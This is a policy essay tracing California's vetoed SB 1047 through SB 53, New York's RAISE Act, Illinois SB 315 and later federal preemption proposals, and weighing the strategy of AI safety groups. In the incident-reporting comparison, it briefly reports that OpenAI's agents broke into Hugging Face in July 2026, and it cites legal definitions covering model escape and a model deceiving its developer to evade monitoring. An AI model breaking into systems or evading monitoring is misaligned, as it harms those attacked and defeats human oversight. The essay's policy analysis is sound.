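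The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered expensive modifications of those models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to:

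- protect a model from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before starting to train it;
- test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep it out of use if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees and contractors take concerns to the state without retaliation.

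The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to identify their biggest customers and find out whether those customers meant to train a model the bill covered.

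### How Wiener softened it

Early versions of the bill went further. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the most powerful models. Developers would have certified their compliance to the division under penalty of perjury.

The bill's original scope was also hard to defend because it included any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little computing power the newer model used. Training gets more efficient every year, so the bill would gradually have covered much cheaper models. Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, published by a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, made this one of its main complaints. By June, Wiener had added the $100 million minimum.

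Wiener made the largest changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he worked before becoming Encode's general counsel. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

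A few changes made the bill stricter. The June version would have started audits in 2028, but the final text moved the start to 2026. The final text also required developers to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports, while earlier drafts required them to send these documents only to the state.

Wiener said the August amendments met the industry's core concerns but not every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). By then, opponents had been attacking the earlier text for six months. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, blame part of the uproar on unfamiliar legal wording and on perjury penalties they consider arguably unnecessary. Including these provisions was probably the campaign's most avoidable mistake, since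 the sponsors gave up both and got nothing for the trouble they had caused.

### Opponents, votes and the veto

The start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each organised a letter against the bill that more than a hundred start-ups signed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would cripple academic research. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, Democratic members of Congress from California.

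SB 1047's supporters included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic came to favour it after Wiener accepted some of the company's suggestions. Opponents released a poll with loaded wording, and supporters responded with a poll whose wording had been agreed on by people on both sides. In that second poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Two Assembly committees then approved it 8–0 and 9–1. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Some accounts, including Wiener's press releases, give totals that differ from the official ones by one vote.

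Newsom had hinted at a veto earlier in September, when he told a technology conference that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", TheWrap reported. He gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

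In a release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Astral Codex Ten dismisses Newsom's stated reasons and suspects that he was repaying wealthy technology donors, one of whom reportedly lobbied against the bill. The blog supported the bill and has no direct evidence for this suspicion.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left out smaller models looks weak in hindsight, because he later signed SB 53, which leaves them out too. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The complaint about a chilling effect fits his two decisions better, since SB 53 demands much less of companies.

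### Did the campaign use up credibility?

Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, from August 2024, argues that the campaign hurt safety advocates' credibility. According to the article, lawmakers had heard mainly from safety groups while most academics and companies paid no attention, and they changed their minds once they heard from everyone else.

Most of the article's evidence comes from outside Sacramento. It cites a new Republican platform, a Senate roadmap in Washington and the opposition of Khanna and Lofgren. Neither of them had a vote on the bill, and the article doesn't show that either had ever supported it. The state Senate's record shows a smaller shift. Between May and August, votes for the bill fell from 32 to 30, votes against rose from 1 to 9, and the number of senators not voting fell from 7 to 1. Most of the new opposition therefore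 seems to have come from senators who hadn't taken a side in May.

Legislative staff also had time to examine the sponsors' claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) concluded in June that the requirements "are not onerous". It noted that the shutdown rule applied only to models a developer controlled, so the bill did not require a kill switch in open-source models that others had downloaded. Opponents were still claiming in August that it did. If either side lost credibility with the committee's staff over the bill's text, it was probably the opponents.

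Air Street's view is more telling than Reason's because the firm disliked the bill but thought its backers had handled the politics well. Air Street Press says policymakers see safety groups as credible, and complains that its own side was posting memes on X instead of talking to legislators. It does accuse the groups of making one misleading claim, that a rule would affect only a tiny fraction of models, when that fraction included most of the useful ones. A legislator who felt misled by this would have had good reason to trust the groups less.

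Wiener admitted, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is". If the bill's sponsors had told him to expect little controversy, he could easily check that they were wrong. But he worked with two of the three again the next year, on SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as a sponsor.

The Senate's first vote on SB 53 in 2025 was 37–0. If the SB 1047 campaign had badly damaged the sponsors' reputation, at least one senator would presumably have voted no. The vote doesn't prove that senators' trust had grown, since SB 53 was a milder bill and SB 1047 had also passed its first Senate vote easily.

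The veto encouraged people who thought the worry about catastrophe was passing. Bailey (2024) wrote in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* that talk of existential risk was giving way to a more measured conversation. He was wrong about California, where the next frontier bill was explicitly about catastrophic risk and became law within a year of the veto. Bailey also urged AI companies to educate lawmakers before bills appeared rather than lobby against the bills afterwards.

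His advice to industry was closer to what happened. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had gathered signatures against SB 1047, later funded the super PAC network Leading the Future. The fight over SB 1047 may have shown them that a state legislature could threaten their investments. But the number of state AI bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so investors would have had reasons to organise even if Wiener had never introduced his bill. An organised opponent makes later bills harder to pass, even if lawmakers believe what safety groups tell them.

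The campaign also seems to have improved the groups' standing on the left, where some people had suspected them of exaggerating AI's powers on AI companies' behalf. Astral Codex Ten points to sympathetic coverage in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. Openly fighting OpenAI, Google and Meta was better evidence of independence than any statement. Two magazines are a small sample, though, and the new allies could alienate existing ones. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, noted that some of the actors who endorsed it didn't believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He warned that AI safety could turn into "just another generic left-wing cause".

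### Did the defeat lead to SB 53?

Revanur credits SB 1047's defeat with building Encode's ties to Wiener's office, teaching a mixed coalition to work together, making frontier AI a familiar subject in Sacramento and getting Newsom's attention. Newsom said the bill had created its own weather system, and he then appointed the experts whose recommendations became the core of SB 53.

The last of these claims has the best support. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited outside experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also promised, in his message to the Senate, to work with legislators on an alternative. Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In their final report,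 in June 2025, they favoured public disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the same account, describing the veto, the expert group and its report in sequence, then stating that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". It would have been awkward for Newsom to reject a bill based on advice he had commissioned, or for opponents to call it extreme when Li had co-led the group that wrote the report.

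Early in 2025, before the experts' report came out, Wiener put two of the least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, into SB 53. In July, after the report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. This was similar to what Ball had suggested right after the veto, which was to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces. Ball had asked whether audits, whistleblower protection or transparency might pass alone.

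People also carried their experience from the campaign into later work. Calvin had explained SB 1047's amendments line by line for one sponsor, and by 2025 he was working for another on its successor. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* to continue working on AI safety legislation, and two of the three did so with the same senator. This supports Revanur's claim about relationships, though the continuity was partly due to the loyalty of one unusually persistent legislator. Sponsors keep much less of what they built in a campaign if the bill's author retires or loses interest after a veto.

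SB 53 also met less opposition than SB 1047. Anthropic supported it by the time of the Assembly committee's final hearing in September 2025. Three large trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would drop their opposition in return for amendments. The committee lists only the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposing it outright.

### What the later laws dropped and restored

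New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the final versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

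| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though developers must say how they use outside assessors | None |
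| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | No new protection |
| Top penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None; existing agencies receive reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

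The largest loss, shown in the first row, is the power SB 1047 would have given the state to argue in court that a company had been careless, whatever its safety plan said. Under SB 53, each company decides how much risk to accept and must then do what it has promised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures, so a company that follows a weak plan still complies with SB 53. Ordinary negligence law still applies to AI developers in California, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

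For a model trained with $1 billion worth of computing power, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's. But SB 1047's penalties would have applied only to violations that caused or imminently threatened harm. Under SB 53, California can fine a company simply for failing to publish its plan or follow it, so a small fine is now available in many cases where SB 1047 would have allowed none.

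SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 counted the theft or escape of a model, or a serious failure of its controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts theft or loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though it also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so, read literally, the vetoed SB 1047 would have given OpenAI a stronger duty to report the break-in than SB 53 does.

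In 2025, Encode also had to defend rules on companies' internal use of their own models. SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have covered any internal use beyond training and testing. SB 53 kept part of this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they needn't publish them.

SB 53 was more modest than SB 1047, but it was still weakened further. During 2025, Wiener dropped a requirement for audits from 2030, lowered the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This is evidence against the idea that a modest first draft protects a bill from dilution, and against the idea that SB 1047 had already absorbed the industry's objections.

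New York weakened its bill in much the same way. As the legislature first passed it, the RAISE Act barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have imposed for the cheapest model it covered. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the fines by 90%. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office to oversee developers. California still has no such office.

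Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires independent audits every year starting in 2028, two years later than under SB 1047 and two years earlier than under the draft of SB 53 that included them. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits. Revanur treats this as proof that each state's law makes the next one easier to strengthen.

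She may be right about the value of precedent, but the laws haven't become steadily stronger. New York's has no new whistleblower protection, and neither California nor New York requires developers to be able to shut a model down. A House bill revived that requirement in 2026. Audits are also worth less without SB 1047's duty of care, because an auditor who can only check whether a company followed its own plan may have to approve a dangerous model.

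### What else could the groups have done in 2024?

SB 1047 might have taken attention away from other AI bills in Sacramento that year. Newsom said he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before the veto. They included AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which requires large companies to offer tools for detecting AI-generated images, video and audio. Most of the bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Supporters of SB 1047 had argued all along that other bills could deal with other harms.

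SAG-AFTRA evidently didn't have to choose between backing SB 1047 and pressing for two bills of its own, AB 2602 and AB 1836. These protect living and dead performers from digital copies made without consent. Newsom signed both on 17 September, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047.

Newsom may have signed some AI bills because he was about to veto SB 1047, the best-known one. Astral Codex Ten suspects he wanted to look tough on AI. If so, SB 1047 helped some of the other bills become law, though outsiders can't know whether he would have signed them anyway. Astral Codex Ten also notes that a court soon blocked one of the laws, a restriction on deepfakes.

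Two other prominent AI bills died at the end of August 2024:

- AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required companies to check automated decision systems for discrimination. The Senate narrowed it to employment, and it never got a final vote.
- AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required companies to label AI-generated images and video. It stalled in the Senate even though OpenAI supported it.

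There is little sign that SB 1047 caused either bill to fail. In 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Bauer-Kahan had failed to pass a bill similar to AB 2930. She also chaired the Assembly committee that defended SB 1047 in June, so she was working on both bills that summer. The sponsors of SB 1047 might have saved AB 2930 by lending it their staff, but they had little experience with discrimination law, and AB 2930's opponents included employers and software companies from well beyond the AI industry.

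The sponsors' more realistic alternative was a narrower frontier AI bill in the same year. If Wiener had introduced something like SB 53 in February 2024 and Newsom had signed it that September, companies would have had to publish safety plans from January 2025 rather than January 2026. That extra year is the clearest opportunity the sponsors lost by pursuing SB 1047. But they had a fair chance of winning a much stronger law, since the bill passed both houses before Newsom vetoed it.

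A narrow bill might not have passed in 2024. The expert report that gave SB 53 its authority didn't exist yet, and trade groups might have fought a transparency bill just as hard if it had been the most demanding one on offer. The industry may have accepted SB 53 partly out of relief that it wasn't SB 1047.

### Why one case can't settle the argument

Only one California exists, and nobody can rerun 2025 without the veto. The passage of SB 53 should make Revanur's account more believable, but not by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill like SB 53 had a 70% chance of passing in 2025 if the SB 1047 campaign had helped it, and a 35% chance if the campaign had hurt it. Someone who began by thinking that help and harm were equally likely would, on learning that SB 53 had passed, raise the chance of help from 50% to 67%:

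0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.67

A one-in-three chance would remain that the campaign had done damage and SB 53 had passed in spite of it.

Much else changed between the two bills. AI models became far more capable. More companies voluntarily published safety plans, which made a law requiring such plans easier to accept. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order and the Senate's vote against the moratorium gave California legislators reasons to act that they hadn't had in 2024.

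New York's RAISE Act complicates the claim that an early defeat prepares for a later win, because it passed on its first attempt. But people across the country had followed the argument over SB 1047, so the act may have benefited from California's defeat, and New York can't show what would have happened without it.

Bauer-Kahan's attempts to regulate automated decisions are a better counterexample because they took place in the same legislature. Her first bill failed in 2023, and AB 2930 failed in 2024. She had the same chance as Wiener to educate colleagues and build a coalition, and she chaired the committee responsible for the subject, but her third version still stalled in 2025.

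One difference is that Wiener's bill reached the governor. Newsom had to explain his veto in writing, and in doing so he agreed the danger was real, promised to work on a replacement and appointed people to design it. Bauer-Kahan's bills died in the legislature, where nobody had to make such a promise. A group that has just lost could therefore look at what the person who stopped its bill has publicly committed to do next. Without a commitment like Newsom's, the group has much less reason to think the defeat will lead to later progress.

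## Should safety groups give up state laws in exchange for a federal safety law?

In 2025, AI safety groups helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws with no federal replacement. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte made an offer that was harder to refuse, in which Congress would impose its own safety rules on frontier developers and states would lose the power to impose theirs. The groups still refused, and campaigned against Trahan. She has since revised the proposal twice, mostly moving it closer to what the groups wanted, but Congress hasn't passed any version.

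### How a broad coalition beat the moratorium

The moratorium in the 2025 reconciliation bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Marcus and a group of state legislators objected that the ban would apply even where Congress had no rules of its own.

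The ban was so broad that it threatened a law favoured by almost every group that had persuaded a state to act on AI. Parents' groups wanted to keep rules on chatbots, unions wanted limits on monitoring at work, and some conservatives disliked the federal government overruling the states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* also includes the National Conference of State Legislatures, which worried about children's privacy and investment in infrastructure.

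MacKenzie reports in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, but not all 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, put $10 million into a three-week campaign. A draft executive order against state AI laws also leaked, which Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, read as a way to push Congress to act. Congress left preemption out of the bill because it had too little support, according to UBS. On 11 December, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead.

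An executive order is much weaker than a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration could still pressure legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. State laws therefore remained vulnerable even though the coalition had kept Congress from overriding them.

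### What the allies owed one another

Although the allies had no formal agreement, each had reason to expect that the others wouldn't make a separate deal. A child-safety group that had spent the summer defending every state AI law would feel cheated if an AI safety group then accepted preemption of those laws in exchange for audits of frontier models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who favours a deal, thinks most of the coalition would never agree to that trade. He also expects safety groups to lose standing with their allies just for negotiating, if the talks fail and the allies find out.

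The allies' obligations to the safety groups are less clear. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, describes a bill that is close to passing when industry offers to drop its opposition if the sponsors cut the frontier safety clause. He doubts that child-safety groups or unions would risk their own provisions to save that clause. If he is right, the safety groups were obliged to defend their allies' laws but couldn't count on much help passing their own.

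The debt was less one-sided than this suggests. The safety groups also gained from the 2025 fight, because a moratorium would have blocked California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and they couldn't have defeated it alone. A group can also support its allies on child safety while disagreeing with them about frontier models. How much disagreement the alliance could tolerate depended on which state laws a deal would displace.

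### The offer of June 2026

On 4 June, Trahan and Obernolte published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main duties, which would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to:

- publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
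- hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed auditor, to check twice a year whether they were complying and whether their framework was adequate;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent.

A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day. The draft also protected employees and contractors who reported violations.

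In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy the models. Trahan's office listed the state laws that would be preempted, including a California law on disclosing training data. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

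The draft's audit requirements were stronger than those in any state law, including the one in Illinois, which requires audits only once a year. The draft's auditors would also judge whether a safety plan was good enough, so a company couldn't pass just by following a weak one. NetChoice, a technology trade group that liked the draft overall, complained about its "aggressive auditing regime", which suggests that industry would have given something up.

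But the states would lose three years in which to respond to new dangers. The federal centre that licensed the auditors would also lose its powers after three years, and everyone would have to start again unless Congress renewed them. In a letter against the ten-year moratorium, Massachusetts legislators led by Senator Michael Moore (2025) predicted that industry would resist any regulation of its entrenched systems once the moratorium ended. A three-year freeze would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

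### The campaign against Trahan

In May, before the draft came out, ARI, Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others started a petition urging Trahan not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. Encode's *Coalition of civil society, tech policy, and voter engagement groups* gives an early count of more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) polled likely voters, called the talks with Obernolte a "MAGA-blessed AI deal" and said it hoped Trahan would withdraw from the talks.

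ARI launched its ads on 1 June, three days before Trahan and Obernolte released the text. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, the ads directed people in Trahan's district to call her office and stressed risks to children and civil rights. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes an ad that plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines linking chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting, and ends with an appeal to viewers to tell Trahan not to block state AI guardrails.

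Her draft bill left state laws on the use and deployment of AI in place, but most people would take that ad to mean that it would stop states from protecting children from chatbots. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, was more careful in the *Boston Globe*, acknowledging that the draft "does not ban every state AI law".

ARI did have an argument for the broader claim. A law requiring companies to build chatbots that don't encourage self-harm could count as regulating either the use of AI or the development of a model, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue in court that it regulated development. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states made a similar point in a letter organised with ARI's help, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). A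 Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort, and Fiefia of Utah signed.

The legal worry was reasonable, but the ad presented a possible result of litigation as the bill's purpose. Massachusetts voters wouldn't read the draft to check, but Trahan's staff, who wrote it, would know that the ad misrepresented the bill.

More than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen, also asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, in a letter organised by Demand Progress. The Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* quotes the signatories' argument that states have passed very few laws regulating AI companies and have deliberately made those laws similar, so companies don't face the conflicting patchwork they complain about. That is largely true of frontier safety, since New York amended its law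 to match California's more closely, but less true of chatbots and automated decisions.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state laws "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That might be true for a group that cares only about child safety, but it is an exaggeration for a frontier safety group, which would gain audits twice a year. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave a fairer account. He praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it didn't go far enough to justify overriding the states.

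### How the FRONTIER Act changed the price

Trahan kept negotiating. On 9 June she told reporters that "something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). On 23 July she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The bill kept the audits. It also added a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violating an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

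Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws that states had already passed. The bill expressly leaves states free to protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate the people who deploy or use AI.

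A child-safety group could fear for its own laws under the June draft, but the July bill mainly threatened the three frontier safety laws. The safety groups themselves, rather than their allies, now had the most to lose from the deal, so accepting preemption would have been less of a betrayal of those allies.

One ally, the consumer group Public Knowledge, had opposed the June draft but offered to work on it with the sponsors. It then called the July bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Trahan thanked the group for its good-faith criticism.

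Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the revisions but pointed out that the preemption, which the sponsors had narrowed, no longer had an end date. State laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. ARI also objected that companies would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release, and that whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations.

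The gap before audits began was the easiest of these flaws to fix. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, suggested leaving state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. It otherwise praised the bill.

*What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects that praise and more, most of it qualified. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though his *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had judged that the June draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption. Leicht said the July bill was worth going for. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction" but said important problems remained.

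Encode had helped run the petition against Trahan just weeks before her office quoted Calvin. She evidently still valued its opinion, and the petition may have made Encode's praise more valuable, since everybody knew the group was willing to object. ARI, which paid for the advertisements, isn't on her list. She may have left it off because she resented the ads, or because ARI was still calling for critical changes to the bill.

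### What the September letter ruled out

By September, senators were working on a bill of their own. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, hoped to require testing with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The talks also covered blocking some state laws, so safety groups again faced a trade between state laws and federal safety rules, this time with Cruz, the Republican committee chairman who had championed the moratorium.

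On 16 September, while senators were working on their bill, twenty organisations sent them a letter setting out minimum terms (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The first two conditions were government-set standards and independent audits, and the third was a federal floor.

That condition ruled out the exchange that Leicht recommends, however strong the federal rules were, and it ruled out section 9(b) of the July bill. Public Knowledge backed that bill and also signed the letter. A group can consistently call a bill the best so far and still ask for more, but an office reading both documents might wonder whether Public Knowledge would oppose the bill over preemption.

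To agree on the letter, the groups put off measures that some of them had wanted. ARI complained in July that the FRONTIER Act had no channel for whistleblowers, but two months later it signed the letter, which left whistleblower protection out of the minimum. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had both sponsored whistleblower provisions in California, accepted the same omission.

Allies also compromised. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us work mainly on children and technology, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank on family life. All three signed terms about frontier models that put new chatbot rules for children in the second tier. This is some evidence against Leicht's view that the allies wouldn't support a narrow safety request. But signing a letter takes little effort, and SEIU and other unions from the June letter didn't sign this one.

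Public red lines like these can help in negotiations. A senator who believes the groups will reject a federal law that bars stricter state rules has a reason to offer one that sets a minimum states can exceed. But the red lines also make it harder for the groups to change their minds. If Cruz offered strict standards and audits in exchange for displacing three state laws, any group that accepted would have to justify its decision to nineteen others.

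### Leicht's case for a deal

Leicht wrote his main argument in autumn 2025, before the June draft. He wanted Congress to preempt a fairly broad set of state AI laws and to pass strict but narrow rules for frontier developers. He thought copying SB 53 into federal law wouldn't win over the safety groups, so the deal would also need something like light testing before release.

Leicht's argument depends on how rising public concern about AI affects safety groups. Most advocates expect it to help them, and Leicht agrees that it strengthens them against companies that oppose regulation. But voters care most about jobs and children, and legislators can address those worries with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Safety groups could therefore be on the winning side while losing influence over what that side asks for. Delay would keep their opponents from getting preemption, but it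 would not get the groups a frontier law.

He also thought an industry super PAC could easily get a frontier safety clause removed from a larger bill, because few voters would notice. He didn't expect the midterms to help much, because a new Congress would be more partisan and January 2027 was a long time away by the standards of AI development.

After the groups rejected the June draft, Leicht added an argument about credibility. *The Flood* describes a hypothetical legislator who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition on economics, copyright or privacy. After seeing ARI's ads against Trahan, that legislator might avoid the subject, and the groups would lose a possible ally without ever finding out.

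Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that the bill would "in all likelihood" never pass. He also calls each group's choice reasonable on its own. But he objects that nearly all the prominent safety groups made the same bet, which left no organisation to support a legislator who wanted to try something else.

In the 2025 essay, he suggested that groups tied to the coalition could voice mild reservations in public while privately telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight a deal. This part of his advice would be dangerous for a group that depends on trust. Staffers talk to many lobbyists, so the group's allies would probably learn of those calls. The people whose support it most needed would then know it had misled them and have good reason to doubt its next public statement.

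### The case for keeping the state laws

Leicht interprets the groups' refusal as a bet that they will get a better offer later. But in their statements on the June draft, ARI and its partners mostly argued that the terms were bad, which would be a good reason to refuse even if no better offer ever came.

Carson mainly argued that states had acted repeatedly while Congress stalled. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, he called restricting the states "a generational mistake". The Tech Oversight Project added that Congress has no history of passing a comprehensive technology law and then updating it. If so, any error in a federal law could last for decades, while state legislatures such as California's or New York's can return to a subject the following year.

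State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal one. The more state laws there are, the more industry may offer to replace them, and a group that gives them up early loses that leverage. But the leverage lasts only while companies dislike the laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and if other developers come to find state laws tolerable, they won't offer much to replace them.

The strongest reply to the groups is that no state can do some of what they want. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, rather than the states, must act decisively now because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. California can't control exports of chips or negotiate with China, and it has no classified intelligence about how foreign governments use AI models.

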